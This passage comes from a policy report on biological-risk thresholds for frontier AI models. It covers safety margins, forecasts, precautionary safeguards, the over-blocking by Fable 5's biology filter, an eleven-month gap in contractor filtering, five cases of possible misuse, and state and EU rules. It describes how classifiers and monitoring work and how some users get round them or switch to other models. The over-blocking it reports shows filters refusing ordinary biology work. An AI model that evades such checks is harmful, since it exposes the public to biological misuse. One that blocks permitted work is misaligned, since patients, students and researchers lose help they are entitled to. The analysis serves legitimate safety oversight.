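The same calculation run backwards gives the measured score at which a developer should act.

| Chance of a crossing the developer will accept | Act at this score if steps are always ordinary | Act at this score if there is a 10% chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 | 78 |
| 5% | 79 | 73 |
| 1% | 74 | 65 |

The possibility of a jump widens the margin in every row, and widens it more for a more cautious developer. A developer that will accept only a 1% chance needs a margin of 35 points instead of 26. Today's model, at 80, is already past the action level in five of the six cases, although it is very probably below the threshold.

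Better testing only modestly lowers the chance of a crossing. If testers cut the standard error from 5 to 2, the chance of an ordinary crossing falls from 6% to 3%. When the possible jump is included, the total chance falls from 13% to 10%, and even perfect measurement of today's model would leave it at about 10%.

Testing more often helps more. If two ordinary models arrive before the next test, the second has about a 34% chance of being over the threshold, compared with 6% for the first. If the evaluator's estimate of the threshold also has a standard error of 5, the chance for a single ordinary step rises from 6% to 10%.

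The 10% chance of a jump is the hardest number to estimate. If each release had a 10% chance of a jump, a developer would still see ten releases in a row with ordinary gains about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). SecureBio's steady index is therefore only mild evidence that the next step will be ordinary. The estimate has to rest largely on arguments about bottleneck stages and new tools, and evaluators disagree about those.

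### Warning levels below the threshold

Google DeepMind has built its policy around early warnings from the start. It calls its thresholds, including CBRN uplift level 1, critical capability levels. In version 2.0 of its framework, the company planned to run "early warning evaluations" on its most powerful models, with an "alert threshold" to flag that a critical level might be near. It also planned to evaluate any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability over earlier ones and, where appropriate, to assess the likelihood of such an increase before and during training. These plans directly address a jump in ability between models, provided that someone recognises an exceptional model early enough.

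An alert is useful only if it leads to action. Under version 1.0, if a model reached the alert before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development, or take other measures such as running more precise early-warning tests. Running a more precise test is reasonable if the first was crude, but it also lets a developer keep testing until it gets a reassuring result, unless the developer says beforehand which test will be the last.

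In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear at a lower level of ability than its critical levels. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching a tracked level triggers assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk. Google DeepMind (2025), in an announcement it has since updated, says the new levels apply "in certain domains".

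A 2026 proposal would similarly add warning levels between Anthropic's two biological thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, which would remain as red lines. The warning levels would be tied to particular bottlenecks. Developers would choose measures they can collect, such as how long participants take to finish a task with the model or how much human correction its work needs. They would commit in advance to the safeguards required at each level.

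The argument for this starts from the fact that an evaluator needs more evidence to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2 than to conclude that it hasn't. The first conclusion requires signs that the model can help with the whole path from design to deployment, while one missing or uncertain stage is enough for the second. No ethical test can cover the whole path, so even evaluators acting in good faith will tend to conclude that a model hasn't crossed. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5 fits the pattern, because the company judged the model to be below CB-2 and added new blocks anyway, although no rule required them.

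Part of this imbalance is justified, because an attack fails if any one stage fails. But it becomes a problem when a developer assumes the model can't help with a stage it hasn't tested. Warning levels would reverse the burden of proof in such cases. Once partial evidence reached a stated level, the developer would have to explain why it was not adding safeguards.

The expert protocol trials show how such a level might work. Anthropic could have promised to add extra safeguards once protocols written with a model averaged fewer than three critical failures. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would not have triggered the safeguards, but outsiders could have seen that the average was getting closer to three.

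The proposal does not specify the warning levels, and choosing them would raise many of the same disagreements about what counts as significant help. The tasks used to measure progress would also have to stay the same. Anthropic changed the task between its June and November exercises, so a warning level based on time saved could have been reached in June but not in November because of that change alone.

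### How good have the forecasts been?

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as a High model.

This forecast was easier to get right than it looks. OpenAI decides for itself which models count as High. It had also built biological evaluations that run during training, so it may already have seen early results from the models it was warning about. The designation was also a precaution. When GPT-5 came out in August, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The forecast was right in the sense that OpenAI could soon no longer rule this out.

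The warning was more useful for preparation than for prediction. OpenAI had already put early versions of its planned safeguards on o3, which was still below High, and used the experience to fix problems in its monitoring and human review. Outsiders who needed to prepare, such as governments or companies that make DNA to order, had about a month to do so.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, conducted between December 2024 and February 2025. The institute asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change if AI reached various abilities by early 2026. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists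 on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match that team until after 2030, but by April 2025 Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio had found that o3 already did. Those participants were wrong by at least five years about something that happened within months of the survey, even though 27 of the 46 experts surveyed reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Models had probably also reached another of the abilities in the survey, giving strong answers to long-form questions about creating biological threats.

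The two risk figures also show roughly how unlikely they thought it was. If one person held both views, with q as the chance of AI matching the team by early 2026 and r as the risk if it didn't, then

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r.

Since r can't be negative, q can't be more than 20%, and it would be lower for any realistic r. (Medians from a group needn't obey this equation exactly.)

The experts who gave the 1.5% figure were imagining a world in which AI had beaten their expectations by years, and they may have assumed that it would be far more capable in other ways too, so the figure can't be taken as the current risk. Later in 2025, after o3's result, Parry and colleagues put a similar question to a different panel, which also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The median was still 0.3%, so the second panel either didn't know about o3's result or didn't think it made an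 epidemic five times as likely.

That second panel then overestimated how much models would help novices with laboratory work in the Active Site trial. Forecasters had expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did and practical help to arrive sooner, so a developer can't correct expert forecasts simply by assuming that everything will happen earlier. Most of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial results did not lower their estimate of the larger risk. Thirty left it unchanged, nine raised it and 26 lowered it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

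Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. In the first round, a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed considerably after panellists saw the trial results and each other's forecasts. Some of the narrowing may be due to learning, but people also move towards a group's view when they can see it.

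None of these forecasts is precise enough to set a narrow margin. Developers could build a better record by publishing, before each model finishes training, the score they expect on a fixed set of tests. After ten releases, outsiders would know how large the typical error was and whether the forecasts tended to be too high or too low. Anthropic's early policies required forecasts of this general kind, although the company called them informal and didn't treat them as commitments.

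### What a wide margin costs

A developer that leaves a margin wide enough to catch jumps will usually act long before a model crosses the threshold. In the example, a developer that accepts a 5% chance and allows for a jump acts at 73. With ordinary steps of 8 points, that is three or four releases short of the threshold, so the developer applies its safeguards to several models that didn't need them.

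How much that matters depends on what the safeguards do. OpenAI mentions delaying a release, limiting who can use a model and turning off features. When a biology question has both peaceful and harmful uses, it gives the public high-level answers but withholds step-by-step detail and help with failed laboratory work. A student with an innocent question about a failed experiment loses that help too. OpenAI planned fuller access for vetted institutions, which helps established laboratories but does little for people outside them.

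There is a simple rule for weighing this cost. If acting early costs c, and having no safeguards in place when a model crosses costs L, then acting is worthwhile when the chance of a crossing p satisfies

p > c ÷ L.

This assumes that the safeguards would prevent the whole loss. If c is a hundredth of L, the developer should act at a 1% chance, which means a score of 65 in the example with jumps. If c is a tenth of L, it should wait until the chance reaches 10%, at a score of 78.

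A developer should therefore use different margins for different precautions. Extra testing and building filters are a small burden compared with an epidemic, so their margin should be wide. Withholding a model from everybody is a large one and should have a narrower margin. Tracked levels and intermediate warning levels make sense because they let the developer strengthen its response as the threshold gets closer.

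In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to get round safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On those figures, the two measures together would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk. A developer controls only the protection of its own models, so its share of the benefit is smaller.

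Pausing is the most burdensome response, and Anthropic's policy has changed most on this point. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic now says it can't promise to follow its own recommendations for the whole industry if its competitors don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation hasn't yet arisen.

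The argument is plausible for a long pause in training, though it comes from a company that would lose money by pausing. It is a much weaker objection to a wide margin for less disruptive measures, because a developer would fall very little behind its competitors by testing its next model a month earlier or having its filters working one release before it expects to need them.

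## What developers do when a crossing cannot be ruled out

Since May 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, they have mostly acted as if it had. This is precautionary activation, in which a developer applies a threshold's safeguards because it can't rule out a crossing, without finding that one happened. Anthropic explained that its policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, and also if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one.

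### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic had largely made this decision before it finished testing the model. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the lower threshold not to need stronger protections, but it had improved on some harmless tasks used as stand-ins for weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to protect its next, most advanced model more strongly, even if it hadn't established that this was necessary. It wanted the protections working before it needed them, and expected the first version to need a lot of correction.

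Test results, including those from the planning trial with novices, also contributed to Anthropic's decision. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and said it might go back to the old ones if further testing showed that they were enough. It didn't reach the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4, whose more modest gains did not approach the level of concern.

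The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful biological information. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited requests, clearly acceptable ones, and acceptable ones that come close to weapons work. Slower programs checked conversations afterwards, so they were more accurate but could not stop an answer. The company also paid outsiders to report ways round the classifiers, and planned to fix them within days or weeks. More than 100 security controls protected the model's files. One limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would struggle to copy such large files unnoticed.

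The biosecurity experts whom Anthropic consulted thought a model would contribute to an attack mostly by helping repeatedly over a long period. The company therefore concentrated its filters on blocking methods that would reliably get a user answers to a whole series of harmful questions, and cared less about single answers that anyone could look up.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included training the model to refuse suspect requests and sending potentially unsafe ones to experts for review.

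AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that the agent scored about the same on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April. Better test results therefore don't explain the new label. The agent could do more with the same knowledge because it could carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI may also have become less sure that scores at this level were safe.

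A month later, OpenAI repeated this explanation almost word for word for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. So by August 2025 the precaution covered the company's main new model as well as a specialised product.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has been more willing to say that a model is below its threshold, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Its policy also gives it more options in doubtful cases, because the alert threshold and tracked levels let the company respond to partial evidence without treating a model as having reached CBRN uplift level 1.

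A graded response like this is sensible, but showing that a model is below the threshold takes better evidence than showing that it might be above it. Epoch AI counted five biological evaluations for Gemini 2.5 Pro, four of which were automatically marked question sets. Such tests are reassuring only when a model does badly on them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Google DeepMind may have had stronger evidence when it judged Gemini 3 Pro.

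### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is weak, whether a developer applies safeguards depends on whether its rule requires proof of danger or proof of safety. For example, the evaluator with a nearly saturated test and a small trial was left with a 27% chance of a crossing. At that chance, a developer that acts only when it is 90% sure of a crossing would do nothing, while one that acts unless it is 90% sure there was no crossing would apply its safeguards. The two rules disagree whenever the chance is between 10% and 90%, which is where it tends to be after weak tests.

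The choice of rule also affects how much a developer gains from good testing. If it has to act only on proof of danger, then a developer that tests badly will never find any. If it has to act unless it can show safety, bad tests leave the safeguards on, and a developer that believes its model is harmless has a reason to pay for a better trial. (That holds only if the safeguards cost the developer more than the trial would.)

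A developer that can't show its model is too weak to help with biological misuse has to show that its safeguards work. AI Lab Watch points out that ChatGPT agent was the first release for which OpenAI's claim of safety depended on its safeguards. A claim about safeguards is in some ways easier to test, because a developer can hire people to attack its own filters. But it needs constant checking, because a filter can fail on any day, whereas a weak model stays weak unless somebody improves it.

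In 2026 the burden of proof shifted in the same way at the upper threshold. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that tests clearly showed the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic says the evidence for its newest models "is no longer certain". It therefore put much broader biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, even though it had judged the model below CB-2.

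### A worked decision

An example with invented numbers shows what such a precaution might achieve. There is a 27% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. Safeguards would stop half of those extra attacks. The expected number of deaths they prevent each year is

0.27 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 0.5 = 135.

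In almost every year the actual number would be zero, because 135 is an average that accounts for a very unlikely disaster. The assumed danger isn't extreme, since a model that had crossed the threshold would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, about a twelfth of the increase Righetti estimated if AI gave both laboratory and operational help.

The developer has to weigh those 135 deaths against the research that the safeguards prevent or slow down. Suppose a new medicine will save 5,000 lives a year and the safeguards delay it by ten days. About 137 people would die because of the delay, which cancels the whole benefit of the safeguards. Nobody has measured how much research the filters delay, so any estimate of this harm is nearly as speculative as the estimate of deaths prevented.

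| Change to the example | Expected deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|
| None | 135 |
| The chance of a crossing is 5% | 25 |
| A crossing adds only 0.01 points to the yearly chance of an attack | 14 |
| The safeguards stop only a tenth of the extra attacks, because attackers switch to other models | 27 |
| An attack would kill ten million people | 1,350 |

The 5% in the second row is the figure the evaluator would have reached if the trial had had 90% power. That trial would change the decision only if the lost research is worth between 25 and 135 lives a year. If the research is worth 10 lives a year, the safeguards are justified with either trial, and if it's worth 500, they aren't justified with either. A developer can therefore sometimes make a good decision without knowing whether the model has crossed the threshold.

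### What the biology blocks cost

Fable 5 is the clearest example of a precaution causing serious problems for users. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a less capable model. The company acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

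Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision to release the model with a crude filter instead of holding it back for weeks or months to build a more precise one. This let people who had no interest in biology use the model in the meantime. Anthropic also described the danger in stronger terms than either company had used in 2025, closer to a finding than to a doubt. It said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities that the person couldn't find anywhere else.

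In August, Anthropic loosened the filter. It rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, asked experts to comment and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent biology requests to the weaker model about 85% less often. The change mostly helped patients, students and doctors with everyday questions. The filter still caught requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with a margin of requests that were very probably harmless but close to dangerous ones. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

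Fable 5.2 followed in November, with about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security. If the two figures are comparable, blocks had fallen to around 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.6). But the filter still stopped most biology research, so the harm to science had fallen much less than the number of blocks.

Loosening a filter can be right even if it slightly increases the danger. In the worked example, suppose a broad filter stops half of the extra attacks but prevents research that would save 100 lives a year, for a net gain of 35 lives a year. A narrower filter that stops 45% of the extra attacks and prevents research that would save 15 lives has a net gain of about 107. It's hard to tell whether Fable 5's filter improved in this way, because Anthropic's announcement gives a figure for the drop in blocks but not for any change in protection.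 The company says only that the retrained filter still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use ones, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, and that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives an idea of what researchers without access are missing. Mythos 5.1 designed protein binders for 12 targets, and two outside organisations tested them. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. To get ten working binders, a team would need to make about 20 designs at the higher rate and 67 to 100 at the typical one. Binders are often the first step towards a drug, but Fable 5.1 passes requests for this kind of work to a weaker model.

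Anthropic responds by checking who the user is. It already allowed exemptions from its Claude Opus 4 filters for organisations that had an established relationship with the company and had passed checks on their legitimacy, security and past use. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, checks users of Mythos models. The program had enrolled its first participants by September 2026, when only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, organisations could apply for access.

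### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic introduced its classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that this gap involved around 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had left the vetting of these people to outside vendors, many of which couldn't have screened out even the less skilled attackers that CB-1 describes. Nobody received a warning because a setting meant for internal use had switched off logging as well as blocking.

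When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent in the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757, and red-teaming for another 378. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

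The red-teaming conversations deserved more attention than they got. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If 35 of the 378 conversations had come from such an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of missing them all. The sample therefore makes widespread abuse unlikely but can't rule out a few cases. Staff might not have recognised those cases, since honest and malicious red-teamers ask much the same questions.

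Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believes dangerous help takes many exchanges. It was more troubled that there may be similar gaps it doesn't know about. In April 2026 it learned of another gap, which had given a few contractors access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic closed the gap the day it found out.

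An estimate of how many attacks the safeguards stop should allow for such failures. If 5% of attackers in the worked example could find an unprotected route, the safeguards would prevent 128 deaths, only slightly fewer than the original 135. The drop would be larger if the most capable attackers were also the best at finding these routes.

### Five cases of possible misuse

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It believed no company had published such evidence before. Two cases involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties.

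| User | Subject of the work | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists on a reseller's platform | Gain-of-function research on chikungunya virus, planned for a military institute | Filters blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped to edit research documents |
| A researcher in a region Anthropic doesn't serve | Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning and analysis for several weeks, though filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
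| A customer of another reseller | How orthopoxviruses evade immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| A state-supported researcher | Molecules based on venoms, for paralysis and pain relief | Helped to build a catalogue and design software |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesign of toxins | Helped with computer design, and the researcher asked it to keep progress reports vague |

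These cases provide little evidence about uplift, because nobody knows how far the same people would have got without Claude. They were working scientists, so the cases have no bearing on whether a model can turn a novice into a threat. Some of the help was with writing and planning, which saves time but may not help with a bottleneck stage. Cutting a grant application from several weeks to an hour, for example, doesn't make the experiments any faster. None of the five used a Fable or Mythos model, so the cases can't show what the strongest models would add.

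The cases don't establish that the researchers meant harm, and Anthropic does not claim that they did. Work of this kind can help with vaccines or early warning of natural outbreaks. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

The cases are better evidence of demand and of how determined some users are. After Anthropic banned the accounts in the chikungunya case, the platform's operator was back within days. The platform then used other companies' more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would have refused. This is the situation in the fourth row of the earlier table, where safeguards on one model prevent far fewer attacks because users can switch to another.

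They also expose a weakness in verified access. The bird flu researcher worked in a credible institutional setting, and a credible institution is part of what a verification programme looks for. Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude*, quotes Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control, who fears that advanced models may "let bad actors hide in plain sight" behind research that seems legitimate. (Barmann places the bird flu researcher in the United States, but by Anthropic's account the researcher was outside the country and connected through American servers.)

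Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The company also chose these five cases as the most notable of those it had detected, so their number doesn't indicate how common such use is. The cases don't fit directly into Righetti's figures, because he left out attackers working for states.

### Does precaution outrun the evidence?

Critics can point out that no test has shown that a model can enable a novice to make a biological weapon. Epoch AI found that the tests behind the 2025 decisions were weak, and OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High even though it did not score higher than earlier models. The Active Site trial later found no clear benefit to novices from models of about the same generation. On this view, the safeguards of 2025 mostly inconvenienced people who posed no danger.

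Most of that is true, but it doesn't show that the decisions were mistakes. If a developer takes precautions whenever the chance of a crossing is 27%, they will be unnecessary 73% of the time. Epoch AI itself thought Anthropic was largely justified. The filters on Claude Opus 4 were also narrow, and Anthropic expected false alarms to affect only a small part of its traffic, so the precaution could be worthwhile even without a high chance of danger. Fable 5's blocks were far more disruptive. Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger in that case, though it came mostly from small exercises.

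The criticism is more convincing about how precautions end. Anthropic said it might remove the protections from Claude Opus 4 if it concluded that the model was below the threshold, but it set no deadline for deciding and didn't specify what result would settle the question. Within months, better models had replaced Claude Opus 4, so there was less reason to find out whether it was below the threshold. A provisional safeguard can become permanent this way without anyone establishing that it was needed.

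### Do thresholds bend when models reach them?

Other critics think developers are too lenient with themselves. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a forum post from May 2025, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment as it launched Claude Opus 4. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept the commitment, because it had only treated the model as if it had reached the threshold. If a policy imposes further duties only once a developer finds that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can put off those duties indefinitely by taking precautions and never making the finding.

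Mowshowitz thinks this flexibility is now normal. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or otherwise ignore the result. He wants developers to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because the original idea was to agree in advance on what would happen. The rewording of CB-2 shortly before the Mythos 5 judgement gives his view some support.

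In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The most important change in version 3.0, from February 2026, was dropping the pledge to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. If Anthropic can't rule out a crossing and lacks adequate safeguards, it must now assess the risk and publish its reasoning, but it no longer has to stop.

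Anthropic's main defence is still that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. One can also argue that a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody, and that regular public reports at least let outsiders see what the company is doing. The reports have some value. Anthropic published the first in February 2026 and rated the risk from its models as very low, but it did not know that its filters were off for contractors. In August it disclosed the lapse in filtering and raised the February rating to low. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, now credits the company for revealing alarming things it could have kept to itself.

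But a report can't replace a pause, because it comes after the decision and can cover only what the company has noticed. The February report missed the contractor gap, which stayed open until April.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far mostly made good decisions about what to release and when. Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 supports this view, since the company restricted the model more than its own threshold required. But these decisions were discretionary, and nothing in the policies guarantees that the next one will be as cautious. In July 2025, while Anthropic's pledge to pause was still in force, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted a remark by the publication Transformer that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

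## Public rules, outside testing and open models

Developers write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. California, New York and the European Union have added rules since 2025, but none has set its own biological threshold. The rules mostly require developers to have a threshold and to do what they said they would do.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
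|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The developer | The developer | The developer, in measurable tiers fixed in advance |
| Who checks | The Attorney General, for false statements and broken promises | The same, plus a new state office | The EU's AI Office, which gets a report before release |
| What follows a crossing | Whatever the developer's framework says | Whatever the developer's framework says | No release unless the developer judges the risk acceptable |
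| What follows an uncertain result | No rule | No rule | The developer must leave a safety margin |

### What the two states require

The law *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessment, its results and how far outsiders were involved.

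The company must also follow its framework. If it doesn't, or if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the full rules cover.

SB 53 has no rule for inconclusive test results. In such cases, California can enforce only what the developer's own framework commits it to do. That might be to apply safeguards unless it can rule out that the model crossed a threshold, or only to assess the risk and publish its reasoning, as Anthropic's framework now requires when safeguards aren't ready. A company can also rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This would allow a change like Anthropic's rewording of CB-2, made two weeks before it judged Mythos 5.

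Because SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their promises, it could discourage the precise triggers that would let outsiders see how close a model is to a threshold. A court can check whether a developer kept a promise to act when expert graders give a plan 6 out of 10, but it would be very hard to show that a developer had broken a promise to act on "significant" help.

The law may do more good by protecting the people who run the tests. A developer can't punish employees responsible for assessing these risks for telling the Attorney General about its activities if they have reasonable cause to believe those activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. These rules give an evaluator who thinks managers are explaining away a crossed threshold a way to report it, which no developer's threshold guarantees.

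New York's law is very similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

The differences are in enforcement. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must describe its thresholds "in detail", and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and large developers will pay its running costs. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. It might require developers to publish in advance the kind of results that would change their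 conclusions. Reed and colleagues found no such statement in any of the three system cards they examined.

Neither state requires an outside audit. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required one, but only from 2030, because the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee thought the young auditing industry needed time to grow. The final law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and a developer that hardly uses them could presumably comply by saying so.

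### Fifty deaths or seven million

Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the incident involves a weapon, the model must have given "expert-level assistance" with creating or releasing it. Anthropic's upper threshold starts at the scale of COVID-19, which RAND (2026) puts at about 7 million confirmed deaths, or about 140,000 times the states' figure.

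A toxin attack that seriously injured 60 people would meet the states' definition. It would fall far short of CB-2 and might not count as "catastrophic" under CB-1. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a common threshold based on mass casualties would miss attacks that the statutes cover. They describe the statutes as prohibiting such attacks, which overstates what the statutes require of developers. California requires a company to assess and report the risk, but not to keep it below any particular level.

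Developers have a reasonable case for concentrating on the largest attacks. A model that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 people adds one expected death a year, while a model that adds a thousandth of a percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 7 million adds 70. But smaller attacks probably need less help, so models may make them feasible first, and a developer that tests only for pandemics could miss this.

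The states also set an unusual baseline by excluding information that anyone can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Help still counts if the only other source is an older chatbot, so the baseline doesn't rise with each release. Advice about what went wrong in somebody's own experiment would presumably count in full, since no web page contains it.

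Specialised biological design tools probably fall outside both laws, which cover only models designed for general use. If a frontier model and a design tool together cause harm, the harm counts only if the frontier model contributed materially. That could be hard to show if the frontier model only operated the tool.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The July 2025 code of practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties, according to its drafters. The code calls the dangers these models pose "systemic risks". *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, paraphrases one of the code's measures as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds" for each such risk.

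The provider still chooses how much risk is acceptable, but it has to define its risk tiers before it assesses a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that this stops providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. They can probably still adjust it between releases, since the law firm BCLP describes the framework as a dynamic document.

The code deals with uncertainty much more directly than the American laws do. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a provider must quantify a safety margin that allows for gaps in its evaluations and for the chance that someone bypasses its safeguards. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also calls for state-of-the-art measures unless a provider can conclusively rule out the risk. The burden of proof is therefore on the provider, as it was under the policy that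 led Anthropic to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories decide whether to go ahead with developing and using a model, as well as releasing it, based on whether the risks are acceptable. As written, this is closer to Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause than anything in the two state laws.

It is much less clear whether anyone can calculate the margin. Anthropic gave up its sixfold margin for this reason, and the code doesn't make the calculation easier. A provider could satisfy the code's wording with a number that little evidence supports. The AI Office does at least get the provider's reasoning before the model goes on the market, whereas in California the public summary can appear on the day of release.

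### Government testers

The UK and US governments have their own testing bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the simulated network attacks and had early access to the model behind Mythos 5.2. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Steph Guerra, who now leads RAND's work on AI and biology, built up the federal government's capacity to test models for national security risks while she worked at NIST.

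Government testers can give several companies' models the same test, and they may know things about weapons and attackers that no company does. That knowledge could help with the weakest premise in Righetti's estimate, the number of people who want to cause an epidemic, although outsiders would have to trust the government's answer.

Outside evaluators' main weakness is their lack of power over what happens after a test. SecureBio complains that their access varies between developers, that companies often decide what they may test, and that nothing obliges a developer to act on the findings. A government institute that tests by agreement has much the same problem, because a company that dislikes the results can offer less access next time.

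SecureBio proposes that the US government require independent biological testing of every model it buys or uses. Developers that submit to testing and fix the problems found would get some protection from lawsuits. This is a sensible way to get more models tested without a licensing system, but it depends on good tests. If a developer could earn the protection by passing saturated question sets, it would have less reason to look for dangers that those sets can't detect. The same worry applies to a voluntary scheme that Virginia is studying, in which expert bodies would check models against safety benchmarks and award a seal of approval.

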